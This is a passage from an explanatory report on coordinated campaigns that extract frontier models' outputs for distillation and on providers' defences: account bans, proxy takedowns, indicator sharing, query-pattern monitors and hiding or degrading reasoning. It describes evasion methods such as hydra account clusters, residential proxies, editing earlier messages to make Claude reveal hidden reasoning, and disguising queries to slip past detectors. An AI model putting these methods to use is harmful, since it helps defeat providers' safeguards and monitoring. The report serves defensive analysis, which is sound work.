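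OpenAI also bans accounts in large numbers. It reported acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and said the pace rose significantly over the summer of 2026, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes investigations into coordinated extraction as part of its approach, alongside classifiers and API protections. A sensationalist Chinese press report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), adds that OpenAI takes down whole networks at once and that one exposed account brings down every account connected to it. The second claim reads like the outlet's own gloss. If OpenAI does work that way, counting a shared card or address as a connection could bring down many innocent people's accounts.

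### Why an IP address is weak evidence

An IP address is the number that tells other computers where to send a reply. It identifies an internet connection, which can serve one person or several thousand. A company's gateway may send all of its employees' traffic through a handful of addresses. Mobile networks put many subscribers behind one address, and so do VPNs, which pass traffic from unrelated customers through their own servers. If one employee runs an extraction script at work, blocking the gateway's addresses cuts off the whole office.

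Internet providers may also reassign an address from one customer to another, so a block with no expiry date can end up affecting an unrelated customer. The location attached to an address is unreliable too. Anthropic says most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's alleged forwarding operation appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Residential proxies make the problem much worse. A residential proxy network rents out home internet connections, usually without the householder's knowledge, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. These networks differ from the proxy networks that resell model accounts, though a reseller may well be a customer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that homes join the network through devices with preinstalled malware or apps with hidden proxy code. Services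 can then flag or block the householders' own legitimate traffic.

Suppose a campaign uses 1,000 home connections, and one household in twenty also uses the provider's model. Blocking all 1,000 addresses would cut off about 50 innocent households. The copier would lose very little. Google estimates that NetNut, one such network of home connections, had at least 2 million devices, so 1,000 would be at most 0.05% of them.

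IP addresses are more useful for connecting accounts than for blocking them. Anthropic listed matching addresses among the evidence for its February attributions. Two accounts that repeatedly switch to the same new address at the same time are suspicious, even if the address belongs to an innocent household. A provider that blocks addresses can limit the harm to legitimate users by blocking those of rented servers rather than homes or offices, and by letting each block expire after a few days.

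### What proxy takedowns achieved

Companies can try to shut down the network that rents out home addresses instead of blocking the addresses themselves. Google took this approach in January 2026 against IPIDEA, which Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) describes as one of the largest such networks in the world. Google had IPIDEA domains removed and said this left the network's operators with millions fewer devices. Research by the security firms Spur and Lumen informed the operation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google had seen more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses in one week that month.

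In July, Google, the FBI, Lumen and others acted against NetNut. Google disabled the Google accounts that NetNut used to control its malware, passed technical details to other companies and law enforcement, and had Android's built-in protection warn users and disable apps known to contain NetNut's code. Google believes this cut NetNut's pool by millions of devices.

The market survived these operations, though they removed capacity. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that after the IPIDEA takedown, operators who had lost devices bought capacity from their competitors and carried on as resellers. Google also has high confidence that many popular residential proxy services were selling NetNut's connections under their own names. Customers of those services may have seen only a change of supplier.

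Google's figures count criminal and espionage groups, so they do not show how much the takedowns hindered model copying. Anthropic's account of Alibaba gives a rough indication. It describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that relied on residential proxies, in a campaign whose traffic Anthropic measured between May and July 2026. This was months after IPIDEA lost its domains, so home connections were evidently still for sale.

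### Payment methods, regions and resellers

The same pool of accounts used virtual cards, which are card numbers that a bank or payment company issues without a physical card. A provider could make new accounts harder to fund by refusing all virtual cards, but ordinary businesses also use them to cap what each department spends. Refusing a whole type of card can also shut out customers who have no other way to pay abroad. A provider can refuse a card that the cardholder has reported stolen and hurt almost nobody.

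Closing a region affects more people than any other measure in the table, and copiers may be the least affected of them. A laboratory can pay for a proxy network that gives its traffic an address elsewhere, while a student in the same city loses access. The closure also creates customers for the resellers. Anthropic acknowledges that services for getting around its access restrictions have produced a secondary market, where laboratories can buy other people's saved conversations. Ordinary users in closed regions thus help pay for infrastructure that copiers use, and their traffic helps hide the copiers' own. Companies that close regions mostly do so for national-security reasons, so they may still have reason to close them despite this effect on copying.

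Model owners also sell access through cloud platforms, and other companies run aggregators or routers, which let customers use many models through one account. A model owner may see only the intermediary's account and know nothing about the person behind each request. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some aggregators automatically obscure users' metadata, and that Chinese developers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Blocking a single aggregator would therefore disrupt its honest customers for longer than it would disrupt a copier whose software switches routes automatically.

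From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires model routers and AI gateways to obtain prior authorisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features are exempt. Authorisation lets OpenAI agree on record-keeping and customer checks with a router in advance, and threaten a penalty short of total disconnection if the router breaks the rules. Small routers will bear most of the burden, since they have fewer lawyers and less to offer OpenAI in return.

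Blocking one route is more effective if the other routes close at about the same time. The three agencies therefore want model providers, clouds and aggregators to compare what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they share technical indicators with other companies. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies do not specify who should convene a wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have. Competitors have reason to be careful about pooling customer information, and sharing it could also spread false accusations.

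### Banning at once or watching first

A provider that has found some of the accounts in a campaign can ban them immediately or watch them for a while first. Watching can uncover more accounts, because investigators learn from the known ones what to look for. It can also reveal what the copier wants, as Anthropic saw when MiniMax's traffic moved to a new model. But the copier keeps getting answers while the provider watches.

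A quick ban could have missed many of the users linked to the July extraction campaign against OpenAI. According to Infobae's summary of the company's account, activity began at low volume on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, or about four each. Further investigation found a related group of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had completely stopped the activity by 28 July. Even if all of the 4,000 accounts belonged to that group, banning them alone would have left some 11,000 users in place. OpenAI may have discovered the earliest activity only by looking back through its logs, so the four weeks between the first request and the last do not necessarily mean that it chose to watch before acting.

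A provider can sometimes limit copying by waiting before it bans accounts. In an example with invented numbers, a campaign collects 50,000 exchanges a day, and the provider has found accounts that send 20% of them. If it bans those accounts today, the copier notices and changes its habits, and the provider needs another 20 days to find the rest, which collect 40,000 × 20, or 800,000 exchanges, in that time. If the provider instead watches for five days, finds every account and bans them together, the copier collects 250,000. In general, the copier collects less if the provider watches for w days and then bans every account than if it bans the known accounts immediately, provided that w < (1 − f) × d, where f is the share of traffic the provider can stop today and d is the number of days it would then need to find the remaining accounts.

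If the provider has already found 90% of the traffic, the result reverses. An immediate ban then allows only 5,000 × 20, or 100,000, further exchanges, and watching for more than two days is worse. The formula understates the losses under both options because it assumes that watching eventually finds every account and that the copier opens no new ones. It also assumes that the surviving accounts do not take over the work of the banned ones, which would leave the partial ban with no benefit.

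High volume alone can be enough reason to block immediately. At Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, watching for six days without blocking would have let through more exchanges than all three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February combined. Stolen keys also call for immediate action, because the owner is paying for the traffic. NIST's 2012 guide to incident response called delayed containment dangerous and told responders to consult their lawyers before allowing a known compromise to continue.

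Waiting is also financially awkward, because a provider that keeps watching copiers keeps collecting their payments, at least from accounts with genuine payment details. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers, The Tribune reports. A provider would do well to record at the start why it is waiting and when it will stop.

Banning a few accounts at a time is usually the worst option. If a provider bans only the accounts that share a payment card, the copier can work out that the card led to the bans and stop sharing cards. Banning the whole cluster at once makes the cause harder to identify, because accounts caught by a shared card disappear at the same time as accounts caught by their timing or content. The copier can still learn something from any account that survives, since it must have lacked whatever connected the others.

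A cluster-wide ban covers only the accounts that the provider has linked to the cluster. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. This second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so finding it could have exposed three campaigns. The ban on the first pool may have revealed the second, but it is unclear from Anthropic's report whether the company knew about both beforehand.

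Cluster-wide bans also make a mistake more harmful. Wrongly banning one of an insurer's ten accounts slows its claims processing, while banning all ten stops it. The provider should therefore call a large, well-known business before banning it, even though the call would warn a guilty one. The provider loses little by banning first when the cluster is a thousand accounts with disposable email addresses and no history.

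A provider can close a cluster of accounts without knowing who is behind it, because false registration details or forbidden resale are reason enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI publicly linked a core part of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The bans may have been right even if OpenAI is wrong about Moonshot. Anthropic prefers to attribute activity first, which makes more sense when excluding a whole organisation. Attributing first need not be slow. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic says it has sometimes banned accounts in less than two hours, which would be possible if the new accounts belonged to a network that investigators had already mapped.

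A provider can also refuse the most revealing requests, or lower the limits on a suspicious group, while it continues to investigate. The copier may notice the change. The three agencies say that Chinese developers run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

### Logs, stolen keys and appeals

Before closing an account, the provider has to secure its records, because many systems delete data on a schedule and some begin the countdown when an account closes. The records worth keeping include the requests and answers, their times, the keys and payment details used, and the signals that led to the ban. Anyone reviewing the case later will need the answers to estimate what the copier gained and the signals to check whether the ban was right. Current NIST guidance calls for preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data, which in practice means keeping an unaltered copy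 and a record of who has handled it.

Some of these records may never have existed, because certain business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. In a passage on biological research, Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement as one way institutions linked to hostile states evade its controls, and argues that identifying misuse requires some retained data. A provider can still keep billing totals and timing for these accounts, but it will not be able to determine what was copied.

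Preserved logs can also contain private information about people who did nothing wrong. The conversations that Chinese developers allegedly passed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of end users, many of whom did not know that Anthropic would receive their data. A provider that keeps such material as evidence should restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it. The provider may also be the only party able to tell those people where their data went.

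The owner of a stolen key needs to hear about it quickly, preferably when the key is revoked, because otherwise the first sign may be a broken product. A useful notice identifies the key, gives the dates and volume of the suspicious traffic, and explains how to replace the key. The owner can then dispute the charges and look for the leak, which may have exposed other credentials. Anthropic's description of its measures against illicit distillation does not mention notifying key owners, though it says the fraud harms legitimate customers.

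Users whose accounts were blocked by mistake need to be able to appeal to a person who can see the evidence, ideally not the person who ordered the ban. The provider has to explain enough for the user to respond, but not so much that a copier learns which signals to avoid. For example, it could tell a customer that it suspects resale and ask who uses the ten accounts it has linked, without revealing how it linked them. Copiers will appeal too, because getting an account reinstated may be cheaper than opening a new one, so reviewers should ask for documents such as contracts, invoices or published work.

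A business whose product has stopped working because its account was blocked needs a quick decision on its appeal. A provider could restore access at a low rate limit during the review, which would keep a small customer running and limit further copying if the appeal turned out to be false. Restoring access automatically after a fixed period would be too lenient, because a network with thousands of accounts could regain them all by filing the same appeal from each.

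The total number of banned accounts doesn't show how often these mistakes happen. To estimate the rate, outsiders would need the number of appeals and reinstatements in copying cases. Even those figures would underestimate it, because some people who lose an account switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

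## Why distributed querying outlasts bans

When Anthropic bans an account in a proxy network, another account replaces it, according to the company's February 2026 post. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters". They spread traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single company can shut one down by closing accounts. The network with more than 20,000 accounts also mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which helped to hide the copying.

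All three developers that Anthropic accused in February appear again in its September report, two of them with much larger numbers. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it reported for DeepSeek in February. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to over 23 million between May and July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the February figures cover unstated periods, but the first round of bans did not end either campaign.

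### The Alibaba campaign and its two counts

Anthropic's largest accusation concerns Alibaba, the Chinese technology company whose AI laboratory makes the Qwen models. Anthropic first made it in a letter of 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the company had no comment on the allegations.

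In September Anthropic gave a much higher figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It said Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba then allegedly saved the reasoning and turned it into training data for Qwen. The requests covered software engineering, long tasks that a model carries out with tools, and kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

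Adding the two counts would count many exchanges twice, because they overlap. The letter covers 45 days. If "May to July" means the whole of those months, the September count also covers 36 of those days and excludes only the last nine days of April.

Anthropic does not discuss what the difference between these counts implies. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the letter took place in May and early June, another 122 million must have followed in the 56 days after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, against an average of 640,000 a day in the letter. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic had identified it, or the June count had missed a large part of the traffic, in which case Anthropic would have been banning accounts from a very incomplete list.

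The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. The letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts. The September report describes two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts, and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, when more than 3,500 accounts were in use. Both documents could be right if most of the 25,000 were short-lived replacements. After Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, which suggests the second was already set up.

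### Volume per account

The campaigns in Anthropic's reports differ enormously in how hard they worked each account.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning captured reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | About 13 |
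| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | Under 6 |

(Zhipu, another Chinese developer, goes by Z.ai abroad. The figure for it assumes that all the counted exchanges went through the 273 accounts.)

A limit on each account can reduce traffic like Alibaba's, but the Moonshot relay sent only slightly more per account than an ordinary user does. In the chat logs that Khilar used to study distributed copying, a typical active user sent about 33 messages a week, and each simulated campaign account sent the same number. Moonshot's accounts averaged about 39, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop many ordinary users.

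A low limit still forces the copier to use more accounts. Alibaba would have needed 500,000 accounts working at once to send 3 million exchanges a day at six per account. Spreading queries thinly therefore protects a small campaign much better than a large one.

### What a replacement account costs

Suppose an account costs the copier k dollars to set up, yields c exchanges a day and lasts L days before the provider bans it. It yields c × L exchanges in total, so each exchange costs k/(cL) dollars in account setup. The table compares a lenient provider with a strict one, using invented figures.

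| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an account (k) | $5 | $5 |
| Exchanges per day (c) | 500 | 50 |
| Days before a ban (L) | 4 | 1 |
| Exchanges per account | 2,000 | 50 |
| Accounts needed for a million exchanges | 500 | 20,000 |
| Account cost of a million exchanges | $2,500 | $100,000 |

The strict provider cuts volume tenfold and lifetime fourfold, which together raise the cost 40 times. Neither change would achieve nearly as much alone.

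Anthropic's June figures give a rough estimate of c × L for a real campaign. The 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts average about 1,150 per account, close to the lenient end of the table. At $5 each, the accounts would have cost $125,000, or about $4,300 per million exchanges. The cost per million exchanges may have been lower, because any accounts still open on 5 June could have kept returning answers.

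The formula assumes that every account yields the same amount each day until a ban stops it completely, and that accounts do not become more expensive when someone buys thousands. The $5 price is a guess and has to cover an email address, a payment method and whatever identification the provider asks for. A provider can raise k without banning anyone by requiring convincing identity documents.

The formula also leaves out the price of the answers. If each exchange costs five cents, a million cost $50,000, and strict enforcement raises the cost of accounts from one-twentieth of that amount to twice that amount. If the copier uses a stolen card or API key, someone else pays for the answers. Accounts then make up most of the copier's spending, so raising their cost matters more. But a key stolen from an established business may have a high usage limit and a good reputation. It could yield more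 exchanges each day and last longer than a new account, which would bring the cost per exchange back down.

A proxy network can split the cost of an account among several customers. If it charges an ordinary user for access and then sells the saved conversation to two laboratories, each of the three pays only part of that cost, so none of them loses much money when the account is banned.

### When the queries are the only evidence

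If a copier hides the payment, network and timing links between its accounts, the provider still has the text of the queries. No test of that text can pick out a campaign that behaves exactly like an honest group, but most campaigns will differ at least slightly, and Khilar shows that a slight difference lets the provider detect them eventually.

If the provider accepts a probability α of a false alarm, the best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks to detect a campaign, where D measures how much evidence each week adds. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a campaign with D = 2.3 would take about two weeks to detect. If the copier disguised it well enough to reduce D to 0.23, detection would take about twenty weeks. These estimates assume that the campaign continues unchanged, that weeks are independent of one another, and that the provider has the best possible test, which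 it may not.

Khilar derives a second limit for a provider that already knows which accounts to watch. If a share p of ordinary queries is already on a subject the copier wants, then over n queries the copier can send pn on that subject without standing out, plus about √(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α)) more. In Khilar's chat logs, p was 1.48%. A campaign that sent 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks could include about 290 useful ones at the ordinary rate and only 51 more. Because of the square root, quadrupling the queries only doubles the 51. The copier can send more useful queries undetected if the provider doesn't know which accounts to watch.

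Hiding a campaign can also make the answers it collects less useful. Khilar trained a very small language model on what each simulated campaign would have collected, then tested it on school mathematics. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 queries raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% as much. Much of the loss came from queries used to make the campaign look ordinary.

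This is weak evidence about large laboratories. Khilar used one small student model and one test, took the answers from existing datasets, and trained with only two random seeds. A somewhat larger student that already had the mathematical skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 queries, apparently by learning how to format its answers. Disguised queries worked equally well for it. So a laboratory whose model already has most of the skill may lose very little by disguising its queries.

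Copiers that run a popular chatbot have another advantage, because their customers send them prompts all day that are both useful for training and typical of real users. Khilar's hidden campaigns ran short of such prompts. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, offered a free trial of its own model and later replayed users' sessions through Claude to produce training data. Most of that traffic began as the trial was ending. Anthropic's investigators suspect that Xiaomi planned the trial for this purpose, though companies also commonly offer free trials to promote new models. Khilar regards relayed requests as the hardest case for any monitor of this kind, but did not simulate them.

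Detection also depends on clean historical data. A monitor learns what is normal from past weeks, so if those weeks already contain copying, it treats copying as normal. When Khilar let a simulated campaign grow gradually during the weeks used for calibration, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. If copiers have used a provider for a year or more, it may have no clean weeks left. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older reference data and checking whether alarm thresholds drift.

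An earlier review of the field, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), also concluded that monitoring query patterns may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary use. Khilar's work adds an estimate of what this imitation costs and a possible way to detect it. The provider slows a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. Because the timing is random, ordinary changes in traffic cannot explain work that consistently moves when the slowdowns occur. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. However, in 82–98% of runs it also flagged an honest team whose software switched accounts automatically, and the full test took twelve weeks.

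### Routes a ban does not reach

Banning an account stops it from getting new answers but doesn't remove conversations that have already been saved. According to Anthropic, some proxy operators save their users' exchanges with Claude, often without the users' knowledge, and sell them to laboratories. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from intermediaries such as third-party apps and routing services. Even if Anthropic had closed every account involved, the vendors could still have sold the same files to any number of buyers.

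A laboratory that buys transcripts gets only what other people chose to ask. If it wants thousands of solutions to one kind of programming problem, it may have to wait for enough to appear or send its own queries. For general training, however, real users' problems may be exactly what it needs.

A laboratory can also run the reseller itself, as MiniMax allegedly did through its shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges for training. The choice of models is poor evidence for that, since a reseller whose customers can already get Chinese models has good commercial reason to sell only American ones. The alleged ownership is stronger evidence, because MiniMax would have had access to the conversations and a use for them. Anthropic published no documents connecting MiniMax to the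 shell company.

Banned customers may also still reach a model through cloud platforms and aggregators, because their requests arrive under the intermediary's name. Anthropic's best-documented example, which did not involve copying, began in May 2026, when it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks involved. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Meanwhile, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partner services that do not retain prompts. A laboratory copying a model, with more money and engineers, could presumably recover at least as fast.

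### Whether blocking is futile

A provider might as well stop banning copiers if accounts are replaceable, replacements are cheap and delaying the copying achieves nothing. The evidence that accounts are replaceable is strong, since copiers have replaced them after every large ban that Anthropic describes in detail. But a new account does not bypass protections built into the model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older, less capable Claude model and to another American company's model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards may not have protected its other skills, since the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable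 5.

The cost of replacing banned accounts depends largely on how many exchanges the provider allows before a ban. At 2,000 exchanges per account, a campaign of 151 million needs about 75,000 accounts, which cost under $400,000 at $5 each. At 50 exchanges per account, it needs 3 million accounts and $15 million. A large company like Alibaba could afford either sum, but it might be unable to find 3 million accounts with plausible identities and working payment methods. Strict enforcement could therefore limit the size of a campaign even when the copier has plenty of money. It would do much less against a campaign of 300,000 exchanges, which would need only 6,000 accounts even at 50 exchanges each.

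The claim that delay has no value is the weakest of the three while American developers' lead is short. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped narrow the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Meserole represents companies that want more action against copying, and his estimate does not separate distillation from other causes. But if the lead is five months, delaying a competitor by one month extends it by a fifth.

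How much a block delays a copier depends on how many exchanges the copier needs. At the average rate in Anthropic's June letter, 640,000 a day, collecting 10 million exchanges takes 16 days. Blocking 90% of that traffic extends the time to 156 days, about five months. If the copier needs only a million exchanges, the same block extends the time from less than two days to 16. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes the threat look more serious and suggests that late or partial blocking achieves less.

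MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that it thought the newest model's answers were worth the effort of switching. A provider would therefore benefit from enforcing most strictly just after a release, when the copier has collected nothing from the new model, because blocking the same accounts three months later would prevent much less copying.

Blocking can make large campaigns slower and more expensive, particularly when it starts early. It works poorly against small, slow campaigns, and it cannot recover answers that a laboratory has already collected.

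### Sharing indicators between companies

A copier that loses access to one company's models can switch to another's, often through the same reseller. The companies could shorten the life of each account by sharing what they find. Suppose a reseller uses the same false identities at three providers, and each provider independently discovers 10% of the active identities every week. An identity then lasts an average of ten weeks at any one provider. If the three share every discovery and act on it immediately, they find 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, each week, and the average falls to 3.7 weeks. By the cost formula, each exchange becomes 2.7 times as expensive. A reseller could avoid this by using separate identities at each provider, but it would have to pay for three times as many.

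The think tank CNAS has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing each other its contents. Changing one word of the prompt changes the code completely. Hashing would have worked well on the fixed prompt that Alibaba allegedly added to every request, provided the companies hashed that part separately. It would be useless for requests that a laboratory forwards from its own customers, because hardly any of them repeat.

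OpenAI's evidence suggests that the companies have findings to compare. Its letter of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party linked the disguised third-party routes to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Employees had also written code to collect answers from American models automatically, according to passages quoted by Just Security. Anthropic described similar intermediaries eleven days later. The two accounts support each other on how DeepSeek got access, but both come from its competitors, and neither shows whether DeepSeek used the same resellers to reach both companies' models.

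A campaign spread over model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators may look unremarkable to each of them. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate steps: sharing information, improving detection and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. The recommendations are not legally binding. The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai copied versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Anthropic's September report covers the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

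The agencies' backing makes the accusations more credible, but it does not confirm Anthropic's figures. Their passage on Alibaba concerns late 2025, several months before the campaign that Anthropic counted. Some of their details are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. Later updates to V3 might explain part of this. Their list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run under a permissive licence, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to train on its outputs.

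In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying. Meserole's testimony suggests that this exchange is narrow. He said that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The Forum includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud platforms, but not the developer of Grok or any start-ups.

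Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because such agreements can raise prices or exclude others. Telling a competitor that a stolen card has appeared on 50 accounts carries little of that risk, but agreeing to refuse a particular customer carries more because the law can treat a joint refusal to deal as an illegal boycott. Companies can reduce the risk by exchanging only technical facts and deciding separately whom to ban. Even so, Just Security reports that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies directly. The American competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and have not yet replaced them.

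A 2015 law already protects the sharing of conventional cybersecurity information from competition claims. In July 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill in Congress that would do something similar for AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to deal with those risks. The article in Just Security supports the bill, and its authors helped develop the proposal on which the bill is based. They acknowledge that commercial and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, which a change in the law would not fix. The bill also wouldn't help companies share evidence about an American start-up that copied their models.

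The White House promised in April to share information about foreign campaigns with AI companies and to help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that existing law gives the government and affected companies no systematic way to share intelligence. Officials may therefore have to decide case by case what they can disclose, and a reseller may have changed its accounts by the time they do.

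Sharing indicators between providers also raises a privacy problem, because the most useful ones often identify someone. A stolen card number belongs to its victim, and a residential proxy's address belongs to a household that may know nothing about the copying. If one provider shares either as a sign of fraud and another bans every matching account, the innocent person loses access to the second provider too. Customers' prompts can be even more sensitive, particularly when a laboratory has forwarded them from people who thought they were using a different model.

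The companies could limit the damage by sharing only the data needed for a match, setting an expiry date for each indicator, and telling recipients when the original provider reverses a ban. A recipient should check its own records for evidence before acting. Otherwise, one company's mistake could cut a small business off from every major model within hours, and the business would have to appeal to companies that know nothing about the original case.

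## Making further answers less useful for training

A provider that suspects an account but can't yet justify a ban can keep answering while making the answers less useful for training. It can withhold part of the model's output, usually the reasoning. It can change the wording of the answers, or the way the model picks its words, so that another model trained on them learns poorly. It can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model. A wrongly suspected customer can still use the service, but may get worse answers.

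### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can hide reasoning traces without changing the answer. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows customers only a model-written summary of its o-series models' reasoning. Anthropic also summarises Claude's reasoning. Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities.

For the pencil problem, a summary such as "multiplied the boxes by twelve and added the loose pencils" is nearly as useful as the full trace. For a programming task with several hundred steps, a summary of the same length leaves out almost everything a student would need to imitate.

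The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so Claude's API returns a reference in place of the full trace. The customer's software sends the reference back with its next request, and the API uses it to look up the original. Anthropic says copiers have sometimes recovered hidden reasoning anyway.

Anthropic has since restricted what customers can do with a trace. Preserved thinking, introduced with Claude Fable 5.1, stops new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Anthropic describes such editing as a common way to make Claude reveal the reasoning. According to KultureGeek, the rule applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026 and also covers Claude Opus 5.5. Older accounts can still make these edits, which spares many existing customers from rewriting their software. Older Claude models,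 which have weaker protections, can no longer read traces from recent ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

In an October 2026 post, Anthropic credits these restrictions, together with its classifiers and bans, with the 90 to 99% fall in harvested data. The figure counts only reasoning tokens. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract these at a rate "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The figure leaves out ordinary answers, which may be all a copier needs if it uses Claude to grade another model's work. KultureGeek adds that copiers may have gone to other providers, so a fall on Anthropic's own platform doesn't show that they have given up.

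### Rewording, corrupting and shortening answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of altering a teacher's answers before a copier sees them. In three, a second model paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the working and left only the final answer, and two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

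The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang trained the student on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks, once without a defence and once with each of the nine defences. Jiang then tested the student on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench), and also scored the teacher's answers under each defence to see what an honest customer would lose.

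| Treatment | Student's maths score (%) | Student's code score (%) | Student's conversation score (1–10) | Fall in the teacher's own maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Freest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 8% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 24% |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 84% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13% |

Jiang divides each defended student's score by the undefended student's. Of the 27 ratios, 26 lie between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception is mathematics without the working, at 0.46. Small differences in the table mean little because the programming test has only 164 problems, so the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is just four problems.

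Paraphrasing fails because a reworded answer that is still correct and complete teaches the student the same thing. Paraphrasing can still hurt customers, because the paraphrasing model sometimes broke working code and lowered the teacher's own programming score by 9 to 12%. Wrong answers hurt customers even more directly, and a copier who can check answers will discard many of the wrong ones.

These results may make the defences look weaker than they are. The ratio compares defended students with undefended ones, not with the student before training. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable. If the teacher's answers could improve it only slightly, a defence could remove only that small gain, and the ratios would stay close to 1 however good the defence was. The two models also come from the same family, which may make distillation easier.

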